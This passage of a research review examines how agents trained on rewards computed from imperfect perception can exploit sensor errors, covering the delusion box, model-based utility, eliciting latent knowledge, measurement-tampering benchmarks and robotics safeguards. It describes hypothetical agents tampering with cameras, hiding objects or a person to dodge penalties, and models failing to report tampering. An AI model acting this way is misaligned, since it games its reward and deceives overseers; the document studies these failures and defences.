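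Longer tasks are harder. With 80% confidence, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four and did very badly with five. If each required signal has an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole sequence is correct is 51% for three signals but only 33% for five, so ILASP has fewer clean examples of success to learn from. The search also takes longer. In the task with places A to D, ILASP used on average 27% of the total running time at 80% confidence, compared with under 2% at 90%.

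Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These made both kinds of error, at different rates for different objects. Neither Prob-IRM nor the agent with the handwritten machine reached its best performance, but Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the other agent. This test is the closest to using a real detector. Its result suggests that poor labels hurt performance more than having to learn the machine did.

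A comparison with fixed thresholds supports the use of beliefs. When 80% of signals were correct, counting a signal as true above a probability of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every signal, so the agent couldn't learn. Choosing a suitable threshold requires knowing how reliable the sensor is. Calculating beliefs requires this too, but a small error in the estimate won't make the agent discard every signal.

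### Where Prob-IRM can fail

Prob-IRM has the same flaw as Independent Belief Updating. If a robot gets a coffee signal and stays where it is, two more identical readings raise its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect from this in their experiments. They did not use Li and colleagues' remedy because it requires perfect labels during training.

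The learned machine can also leave out a step that the environment happens to enforce. Suppose the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, so every robot that reaches the office has coffee. The shortest machine that fits the examples then checks only for the office. If somebody opened a second door, the learned machine would reward a robot that arrived without coffee.

In theory, ILASP could also switch between two machines forever. Parac and colleagues construct a task in which the robot succeeds by reaching either A or B. Adding a rule for the second place carries a penalty of 6 points, and ignoring the examples that would need it carries a penalty of 5, so ILASP learns a machine that accepts only one of the two. Once enough examples of the other kind accumulate, ILASP learns the opposite machine. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because each switch takes more episodes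 than the last, and the hundredth would take about 500 million.

### Better beliefs do not repair the reward

Li and colleagues' agents could learn from their mistakes because their rewards in training came from the true labelling function. A robot that brought pyrite to the depot earned nothing, however its perception module labelled the pyrite. Suppose instead that a camera at the depot determines the reward and mistakes pyrite for gold. A robot that starts on the left side of the grid would then earn more by fetching pyrite, because the pyrite is two columns closer to the depot and each move subtracts 0.02 from its total reward.

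Temporal Dependency Modelling would not help. Its network learns from recorded machine states, and if these came from the same camera, it would learn that a robot carrying pyrite "has gold". Better learning would only make it reproduce the camera's mistakes more closely. Even a robot that could tell pyrite from gold would have no reason to prefer gold, as long as it maximized the reward from the camera.

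Prob-IRM depends on its outcome signal in the same way. If that signal came from a faulty camera that sometimes reported success when the robot reached the office without coffee, the software would record those episodes as successes. With enough of them, ILASP could learn a reward machine that doesn't require the coffee.

Label errors also affect the policy's reward more directly in Prob-IRM than in Li and colleagues' work. Apart from some extra rewards for progress, the policy's reward is the increase in its belief that the task is complete, minus any increase in its belief that the task has failed. A robot that waits at the coffee machine for two more readings could therefore raise its eventual reward for reaching the office from about 0.65 to 0.96, if it recognises the office with certainty. The software learns a new reward machine when beliefs persistently differ from the known outcomes,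 which limits the effect of label errors. The new machine can compensate for some sensor errors, as it did when all the sensors were noisy, but it doesn't correct the sensors.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, go further and train a policy without true rewards or a known outcome. They first train a classifier on a fixed set of recordings with correct labels at every step. The agent then practises new tasks, and the reward machine calculates its rewards from the classifier's labels. This is the computed reward f(M(o)), with the classifier as M.

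Experiments in a grid world with image observations and in a simulated robotics environment used the true labels to judge the results. The agents reliably learned the tasks, including behaviours that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that linked whole instructions directly to behaviour failed. A reward computed from learned labels can therefore be good enough to train on. But in the basic version of the method, the classifier doesn't change after the recordings end. If the policy finds a situation that the classifier wrongly labels as a success, the policy receives the full reward, and no later training step corrects the label.

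## Would it help to reward the state of the world instead of the percept?

A robot rewarded according to a classifier's output can increase its reward by changing only that output. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the extreme case, an agent that can replace its observations with any others through a mechanism they called a delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on the true observation and passes the result to the agent.

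They asked which of four idealised agents, alike except in what they maximize, would use the box:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal in its observations | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, soon | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make observations predictable |
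| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving it alone gives at most Pr + (1 − P), so using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and Ring and Orseau assume that it explores enough to become sufficiently sure. They present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs.

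### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way out. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations. It then computes its utility, which takes the place of the reward, from the states of that model. For the cups task, this becomes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) f(L′(z)),

where h is the history of actions and observations, z is a possible state of the world in the agent's model, and the sum runs over all such states. L′ lists the propositions that are true in z, and f is the same reward rule as before.

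One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a switch that keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random new one. At each step the agent predicts the next setting and gets 1 if it is right. The agent can either watch the switch or overwrite its own view of the switch. An agent that watches is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. An agent that overwrites its view loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. If utility had depended on the observed setting, overwriting would have earned 1 every time.

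This works because observations don't change a correctly updated belief on average. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that cup 3 is in the tray. If it looks, its belief will go to 100% with probability 0.3 and to 0% with probability 0.7, which averages 30%. An action that only changes what the camera records can't raise a correctly updated belief on average. Looking can still be useful, because the robot may then choose a better next action. The update has to take the robot's own actions into account, which is why Hibbard's h includes them. A robot that forgot it had covered the lens might treat the empty picture as evidence. In the Prob-IRM experiments, the robot that could raise its belief by waiting at the coffee machine was exploiting an incorrect update.

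Hibbard also proves, under some assumptions, that such an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function, because it would judge the change by its current function. The result about delusion is more limited because it rests on two examples, not a theorem about a broad class of agents. If the world is fully predictable, an agent that has learned it gains nothing from further observation, though it gains nothing from deluding itself either.

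*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Everitt and Hutter, reaches a similar conclusion for utilities that depend only on the world's inner state and not on the agent's delusions. But it describes another loophole, in which an agent that has to learn its utility function may shift the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, if spoons are less work to collect than cups, a robot that learns which to collect from a person's button presses could try to influence the presses.

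### The hidden cup and the jam jar

Suppose two cups are in the tray, the third is on the table, and the robot gets 5 points when no cup is outside the tray. It can try to move the cup, which works 90% of the time, or slide a box in front of it, which hides it 99% of the time:

| Action | Expected reward from the detector | Expected utility from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup to the tray | 4.50 | 4.50 |
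| Hide the cup behind a box | 4.95 | 0 |

The model-based utility makes hiding the cup worthless, because the model still has a cup on the table behind the box.

Suppose the third object in the tray is a jam jar, and the robot is 95% sure that it is a cup. The expected bonus is 4.75 points. A closer look would reveal a jar with probability 5%, and the robot could then fetch the real cup with a 90% chance of success. Before counting lost time, looking therefore adds 0.05 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.225 points to the expected reward. If the lost time subtracts 0.02 points, the robot looks. But if the robot is 99.9% sure, looking adds only 0.0045 points, so the robot leaves the jar where it is, sincerely believing it is a cup and without deceiving anyone.

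Hibbard accepts this limit in a shorter note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He concedes that the agent needs an accurate model and gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. He adds that such failures are much simpler than self-delusion.

Rewarding the state of the world seems to remove the robot's motive to fool the detector, but optimization still tends to exploit errors in the robot's model of the world, just as it exploits a detector's errors. If the model classifies jars as cups and jars are easier to reach, the robot will collect jars.

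### Finding "cup" inside the model

The formula for u(h) also contains L′, which has to pick out cups among the model's internal states. Nobody can write L′ in advance if the agent has to learn the model. Hibbard proposes giving the agent a specification, such as a description or some pictures, and having software match it to a structure in the learned model. In the worked examples, exactly one variable fits the specification. Hibbard acknowledges that in general a specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a later structure matches.

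A match can also break later, when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model. In de Blanc's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as distinct objects, its goal is no longer defined. A reward computed from observations avoids this crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same. De Blanc still rejects such a reward, because designers care about changes in the world and the agent may manipulate the signal.

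De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one and then apply the old goal. The translation should let either model stand in for the other when predicting the effects of actions and the resulting observations. In the test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, wants to stand at the right end, and then learns that there are five places. A search program found this translation:

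| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, which is the desired result. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also relies entirely on predictions. If two cups look and behave alike, swapping their names changes no prediction, so the method can't distinguish the correct translation from the swapped one. It would therefore not be enough for a rule about the cup that contains somebody's medicine.

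### Goals in the environment

Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the aim of this work with an apricot on a plate. The agent receives camera images and a signal from a person with a button, but the designer wants the apricot itself. Taylor and colleagues (2016) suggest how an agent might learn such a goal. In their example, a person puts a sandwich in the room, and the agent records the state G that its model assigns to this situation. A function φ compresses each state to a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state S is −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖². *ROLL* used the same formula for compressed images, but here it applies to states of the agent's model, so the result depends on which differences between states φ preserves.

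They compare three situations. In A, the agent has put a real sandwich in the room. In B, a printed picture of a sandwich is in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight is on the scale, and the agent has tricked the person into pressing the button. In C, the agent has connected its sensors to a delusion box that simulates A perfectly.

A and B look the same now, but moving the camera would reveal the paper, so φ should separate them if it has to keep whatever helps predict future observations. With the same requirement, φ could also separate a cup from a jar that looks like one, if the two behave differently when the robot tips or turns them.

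C is harder because every future observation will match A. Taylor and colleagues suggest also using the past, by limiting how much φ can change in a single step. Suppose the limit is 1 unit per step, and the state just before the agent enters the box is 8 units from A. The first state inside the box is then at least 7 units from A and gets a low utility. But the limit alone would still allow the remaining distance to shrink to zero over seven more steps. Taylor and colleagues propose this as a research direction and report no test of it.

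### What the designer's own words refer to

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that people want things they infer and never observe directly, such as the happiness of someone they will never meet. What they want depends on latent variables in their own model of the world, and they care about the true values of those variables, not their estimates of them. But the variables may not correspond to anything real. For example, someone can want ghosts to be happy, and an AI with an accurate model of the world would find no ghosts to help.

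The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model also adopts that model's errors, but if the AI uses a better model, the person's goal may be undefined there.

Cups are a much easier case than ghosts. Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts, such as "tree", refer to patterns that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree gives information about others. "Cup" is probably another such concept, though someone still has to decide whether a measuring cup or a cup with a broken base counts.

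### Asking the model what it knows

Instead of locating the right variable, a designer could train the model to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video, the model must in some sense represent the tampering.

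They therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on scenes they understand. At least two reporters would do well in that training:

- The direct translator converts the model's own account of the situation into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

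In the cups task, suppose people label 1,000 scenes and mistake a jar for a cup in ten of them. If the model is always right, the direct translator agrees with 990 labels and the human simulator with all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If people make no labelling errors, both agree with all 1,000 and the labels don't distinguish them. The two differ only on scenes that would fool a person, and those are the scenes where the designer needs the model's answer.

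Extra sensors could make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them. But they don't want to rely on these sensors, because a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them at once.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about this concern in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They distinguish a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which is the agent's best guess. In their example, an AI uses a weather station's reports to answer questions about the weather, but the station's wind gauge is stuck at "no wind". An honest agent that knows the gauge is stuck would estimate the wind from the other readings. An agent that has learned to predict its evaluators' verdict would answer "no wind" if the evaluators trusted the gauge.

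Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances will be an evaluation simulator. Even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training, it may still produce a simulator if they would err in some situation outside it. This second theorem covers training strategies that don't favor any agent over an equally capable one. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal states or favor the honest agent on some other basis. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the agent share the same set of variables, so they don't address ontological crises.

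### The case for stable concepts

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give the most precise reply in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two observations have in common. They prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when either observation alone is enough to determine her variable.

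Any information that the two observations share has to pass through Bob's variable. If Alice's variable can be worked out from either observation, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Bob might use a copy of either observation as his hidden variable, so Alice has a guarantee only if each observation alone is enough to work out hers.

The theorem also allows for small deviations. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the more common result in each. The two results nearly always agree. Knowing one batch of flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that an agent who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can recover the result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

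For a cup, the two observations could be views from opposite sides. Either view shows whether the cup is red or blue, so colour comes close to meeting the condition. But if the jam jar has a label on only one side and looks just like a cup from the other, the view from the unlabelled side isn't enough to tell them apart, and the guarantee fails. The theorem supports the idea that different minds share ordinary concepts, but it helps least with look-alikes. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

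Another reply is that a robot with three cups doesn't need a complete concept of "cup". Taylor and colleagues discuss "conservative concepts", using the example of a system that has to make screwdrivers after seeing 10,000 of them. The simplest rule that fits the examples might accept a tiny, useless screwdriver, which is cheaper to make, while the narrowest rule would accept only exact copies. A conservative concept lies between the two and accepts only clear cases. Taylor and colleagues don't yet have a definition of it, and searching for the object that a classifier accepts most confidently tends to find strange exceptions. In a kitchen, however, a person can pick up and check each object that the robot counts as a cup. Christiano and colleagues likewise suggest that honest answers to quite narrow questions may be enough, even for a very capable AI.

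### Do current models register that something has misled them?

Researchers usually look for such knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a fact from a network's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes usually recovered the right answer from the middle layers even when the model's output was wrong.

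There is similar evidence for vision. *CueClash* (2026) asked vision-language models to draw maps of scenes and found that, in the two models it probed, the maps lost much of the spatial information in the models' internal states. At the point where visual data enters the language model, a probe accounted for 86% of the variation in objects' depth. The information is available there, but the model may not use it. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) used 66 probes on the robot model OpenVLA for statements such as "the bowl is on the plate", which are the propositions that L′ would have to supply.

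Internal activity can also reveal false detections. Before a model writes anything, *HALP* (2026) uses this activity to estimate the risk that the model will describe something absent from the image. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a pathway that contributes to such errors in five models. Suppressing it cut reports of absent objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points.

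A model may not detect that its sensor has been misled. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models' visual pathways. The models often reported the concept as visible and included it in descriptions of real images, but they rarely detected the insertion. The intervention is artificial, but it resembles a corrupted camera feed in that the false content arrives by the same route as real content.

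*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in the answers of 19 language models while they were writing. Every model assigned lower probabilities to the text after the change, so the tampering left an internal trace. Almost none of the models could say what had happened, and those that mentioned an anomaly attributed it to something innocent, such as a typo. The test tampered with outputs rather than sensors, but it suggests that asking a model about tampering would miss information in its internal states.

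Probes have their own version of the human-simulator problem. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the true answer and the answer the instructions call for always agree in a probe's training data, the probe may learn either one, and validation on similar data can't reveal which. It concludes that researchers have to test probes on cases where the two disagree. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) avoids truth labels by comparing a model's internal response to the right option with its response to the wrong ones. It notes that critics of earlier label-free methods questioned whether those methods found knowledge or just the most prominent feature.

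The most direct attempt to test for misled measurements is *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which introduced datasets for detecting when an AI has made measurements look good without achieving the intended result. Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement, and the researchers wanted datasets closer to real tampering.

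### Which results would count

Part of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. Christiano and colleagues want a training strategy that works in the worst case, so they reject any strategy that has a single plausible counterexample. Hibbard asks only that the approach work for agents in the physical world, where designers know roughly which objects to expect. A long run of successful experiments would support Hibbard but wouldn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues.

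The rest is an empirical question that the cups could help answer. Researchers could move a robot's camera behind a jam jar, where the label is visible, and then back to the front, where the jar looks exactly like a cup. They would train a probe for "this is a cup" only on scenes that people label correctly from the last image, and then test it on this one. If the probe classifies the object as not a cup, it is tracking what the model has learned about the object. If it classifies the object as a cup, it may be tracking what a person would conclude from the last image, as sceptics expect.

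Before drawing that conclusion, the researchers would have to show that the model still has the information, for example by checking whether it correctly predicts that the label will reappear when the camera moves. A stronger result for the optimists would be a probe that stays accurate after a policy has trained on a reward computed from it. But if the camera never went behind the jar, the model might have no evidence of the label, and even a perfect probe could then recover only the model's mistake.

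## What makes such a reward harder to exploit?

A designer who has to work with an imperfect perception module can still change how its output becomes a reward. The simplest change is to require more confidence from the module before giving a reward. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that learns partly from attempts generated by a video model. In each round of training, the video model generates 500 attempts per task, a vision-language model judges whether each one succeeded, and the policy learns to imitate those that pass.

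When asked for a plain yes or no on 40 attempts with human labels, the judge model gave 8 false positives and 7 false negatives, so 8 of the 23 attempts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model assigned "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report substantially fewer false positives.

A strict threshold suits this system because wrongly accepting an attempt teaches the robot to fail, which is worse than losing one easily replaced video. After two rounds, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of trials over five tasks, up from 46.0%. A robot that imitated only its real successes reached 75.2%. But this comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure what the threshold contributed.

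The red-cup robot at first succeeds in 15% of attempts and moves the wrong cup in another 15%. If 60% of the successes and 5% of the wrong-object failures score above 0.8, and nothing else does, filtering at that threshold leaves 92% successes and 8% wrong-object failures. The filter removes errors that the model scores with low confidence but keeps those it scores with high confidence, such as when the wrong cup looks red from a certain angle. If training on the remaining attempts also teaches the robot to reproduce that angle, these failures will pass in the next round too.

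### Rewriting the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simulated robot that had to place a nut on a peg. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL checked at every step whether the robot had finished. The computed reward rose during training, but the robot never placed the nut on the peg.

The model's error rates make this less surprising. Gumbsch and colleagues cut demonstrations into clips, some ending before the task was complete and some after. Given the benchmark's one-line task description, the model reported success in 5.3% of the unfinished clips and only 0.6% of the finished ones. The false-positive rate a is therefore 0.053 and the false-negative rate b is 0.994. Their sum is 1.047, just above 1, the threshold beyond which failure earns more reward on average than success.

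Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged examples, and proposes a new version. The software keeps the proposal if it raises

TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it recognises. An instruction that never reports success already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely recovers. The software therefore runs ten searches of 100 steps each and keeps the best result.

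| Task | False positives | Finished clips recognised | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% | −0.05 → 0.15 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% | 0.00 → 0.41 |
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 0.74 → 0.69 |
| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% | 0.32 → 0.07 |

In the last two tasks, 1 − a − b fell, so the robot should have learned more slowly if the errors were constant, but it learned better in both. This is probably because the policy could cause the original false positives, so removing them helped more than recognising every success. With the can, for example, the model often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the robot had picked it up.

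Demo2Reward raised success rates by up to 40% in four other simulated tasks. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after 100 attempts was about 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate from training with a directly measured outcome. These figures are averages of three runs.

The false-positive rates of zero come from the same demonstrations that the software used to tune the instructions. Every clip shows the right task, complete or incomplete. None shows the robot moving the wrong can, so the tuning doesn't favor instructions that rule out this error.

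Some of the instructions are better suited to the model's perception than to the task. One instruction for closing a box is to check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, with no mention of the lid. Policies trained with different instructions for this task reached similar success rates, but a policy trained for longer might learn to lift the box without closing it.

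### Training on the policy's own false successes

Many robot-learning systems use a success classifier, a small network that estimates the probability p that an image shows a completed task. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, describes using log p as the reward, which is 0 when p is 1, about −0.1 when p is 0.9, and −4.6 when p is 0.01. A policy that maximizes this reward can end up in states where the classifier overestimates p. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) traces the problem to the examples of failure in the training data. To rule out exploitation, those examples would have to cover every state the robot could reach.

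Designers can train the classifier on examples of the failures they expect. The classifiers in *PAKT* (2026) learn from about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 other images per task, which deliberately include near misses such as a memory module that is only partly inserted or is touching the wrong slot. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also added examples of false positives and false negatives in some tasks. The *PAKT* classifier stays fixed while the policy trains, so it has no protection against a false success that nobody anticipated.

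A second method, also described in *SERL*, keeps updating the classifier. After each iteration, the software adds every state the policy visited to the training data as a failure. The method can still work even though some of those states are real successes. Suppose the classifier starts with 100 example images of a cup in the tray, and the policy then produces 20 more such images and 80 of a jar in the tray. A classifier that can tell the two apart should give the cup a probability of 100/(100 + 20) = 0.83 and the jar a probability near 0, so the policy would still get most of the reward for the cup but little for the jar.

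If the jar looks exactly like the cup, the classifier has to give both the same probability, 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, and the policy can go on collecting jars. Retraining therefore corrects only errors that are visible in the images. In the 2019 paper, a person labels a modest number of states during training so that real successes aren't labelled as failures, but this doesn't help with look-alikes unless the person has a better view.

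Guo and colleagues provide related evidence from their video model. After training on expert demonstrations alone, it predicted success in 11 of 20 interactions that had failed in reality. Adding the robot's own attempts to the training data cut this to 1 of 20, and the model still correctly predicted 26 of 30 real successes, down from 28. The model predicts videos rather than rewards, but it too needed examples of how this particular robot fails.

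Corrections also have to continue for as long as the policy is learning. Each correction removes the false successes the policy has already found, but the next change in its behaviour may uncover others.

### Asking about situations in advance

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for false positives before the agent acts on its reward. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model that can generate sequences of situations. It then looks for the sequence τ that maximizes

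J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where p(τ) is the sequence's probability under the generative model, so a larger λ keeps the sequence more realistic. J measures how useful a person's answer would be. It takes four forms in turn, which favour high predicted reward, low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward models, and novelty. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models train on the answers.

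Searching for high predicted reward can find the reward model's errors before a policy exploits them. If the model overrates jars in the tray, the search should eventually generate a jar in the tray, which the person can label as neutral.

In one test, an agent practised in the corner of a map that contained its goal, then had to start from the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. The other methods could get feedback only on situations the agent reached during practice, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Their reward models had wrongly learned that continuing past the goal, towards the trap, was good.

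ReQueST also did better than these methods in a car-racing game. It worked best there when the generated sequences had to follow the learned model of the game, whereas the navigation test required situations far from those the agent had practised.

In all these experiments, software with access to the true reward answered the questions, so no answer was wrong. A person may label a jar "good" because it looks like a cup, and the reward model would then learn that mistake from a check meant to make it safer. The search is also limited to what the generative model can produce, so a policy that trains for longer in the real kitchen may reach arrangements that the search never generated.

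### Caution about unfamiliar objects

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, treats the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. That evidence is reliable only for the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's main example, a designer who hasn't considered lava writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, so any value the reward gives lava is accidental.

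Write w̃ for the stated reward and w for a possible intended one. The robot calculates

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) P(w),

where P(w̃ | w) is high if maximizing w̃ in the designer's environments also gives good results under w. No lava was present there, so intended rewards that differ only in the value of lava all fit the evidence equally well. A cautious robot takes the bad values seriously and goes around the lava.

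Suppose the designer of the cups task tested the reward only in kitchens with cups and plates. A jar in the tray could be worth 1, 0 or −1 without changing the results of those tests, so a robot that plans for the worst case leaves the jar on the table. This works only if the perception module can label the jar "unknown". If it labels the jar a cup, the robot treats the jar as familiar. The method can also make the robot too cautious, because a tray with a new pattern is unfamiliar too.

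Several reward models can provide another kind of caution if the robot receives the lowest of their scores. Here are invented scores from five networks:

| Object in the tray | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.90, 0.85, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Bowl at an odd angle | 0.99, 0.98, 0.60, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Jar with its label hidden | 0.93, 0.90, 0.92, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

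Averaging the five networks' scores ranks the bowl above the cup. Using the lowest score corrects this because one network gives the bowl a low score. All five networks mistakenly give the jar a high score, so it still earns more reward than the cup. A policy that maximizes the lowest score will move towards objects like the jar.

ReQueST also uses several networks, but it bases the reward on their average and uses their disagreement to choose questions. Because the networks train on the same data and differ only in their random starting points, they can easily share an error that comes from the data.

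### When an object's identity is unresolved

Another safeguard is to give a reward only when the evidence is clear. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) presents a judge that does this for generated videos of robots. The judge first describes 32 frames without access to the instruction, so it is less likely to report what the instruction calls for instead of what the frames show. It then lists what the task requires, re-examines disputed frames and checks its assessment for contradictions. A final gate sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or if something essential can't be verified.

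In a test on 60 clips that deserved no reward, adding the gate cut the number to which the judge gave a positive reward from 48 to 0. With a different underlying model, the number fell from 51 to 3. On 20 clips that showed real progress, the complete judge wrongly gave a reward of zero to one clip with the second model and made no such mistakes with the first.

Part of this improvement comes from the reward rule. Before the gate, the reward is

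(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P),

where T, P and V are scores for task completion, physical plausibility and visual quality. A clear, plausible video of a complete failure has T = 0 and P = V = 1, which gives 0.30. The formula thus pays for failure even when the judge has recognised it. Only 3 of the 60 clips were impossible to verify, so the test provides little evidence about withholding rewards for unclear scenes. The labels were automatic, and the researchers had used the same clips while developing the judge.

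By default, the reward should withhold points for a cup that the tracker can't identify. If it is unclear whether an object in the tray is cup 3, the robot can receive its point later. Applying the same default to the person would be dangerous, because the robot would receive no penalty while the tracker had lost the person. It could then avoid losing 30 points by hiding the person behind its arm for three steps.

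The rule must therefore treat a lost person as still present, and keep charging the penalty until the camera finds the person at a safe distance. More generally, if X contains every list of propositions that the evidence allows, the safe choice is to pay

min f(x), for x in X,

the lowest reward that any of them would give. For the cups task, this has the following effects:

- A cup that may or may not be in the tray earns no point.
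- Under the no-exceptions rule, a hidden cup counts as outside the tray, so hiding it can't earn the bonus.
- If two cups in the tray may have swapped names, nothing changes, because both possibilities give the same reward. If one of them holds somebody's medicine and the rule depends on which, the robot has to wait.

This is stricter than weighting the reward by a tracked belief. If the robot estimated a 30% chance that the person was near, a weighted penalty would be only 3 points, and the robot might incur it to save time.

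The penalty under the strict rule needs a way to end, or the robot would keep losing 10 points at every step after a person left the kitchen unseen. The software can calculate where the person might be. Someone last seen three metres away, walking at 1.5 metres per second, can't be within one metre until 1.3 seconds have passed. After that the penalty applies, but the robot can stop it by checking the area around itself, which gives it a reason to look for the person rather than lose track of them.

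A policy can still get around this rule by never detecting the person. If the robot keeps its camera turned away from the door, it has no track to lose. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat every unseen space near the robot as possibly occupied. The rule also can't correct mistakes that the perception module makes with high confidence, such as an unnoticed identity switch or a jar reported as a cup.

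### Looking again and adding sensors

More evidence can expose some of these confident mistakes. Re-examining the same video helps a little. When Li and colleagues added this step to an earlier version of their video judge, the number of wrongly rewarded clips fell from 42 to 35 out of 60 with one model and from 55 to 42 with the other. A second look at a video can't recover what the camera missed, but a robot that moves to a new position, as in recovery planning, can capture it.

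Extra cameras have a similar benefit, but it has a limit. Suppose 1% of unsuccessful scenes fool every camera, because they contain something like a jar without a label. In the other 99%, each camera is wrong 4% of the time, independently of the rest. If the reward requires all cameras to agree, the chance of a false positive is:

| Cameras | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.96% |
| 2 | 1.16% |
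| 3 | 1.01% |

Adding a second camera removes most of the errors, but adding a third removes almost none. Optimization makes the remaining 1% more important, because a policy can learn to produce exactly the scenes that cause these errors.

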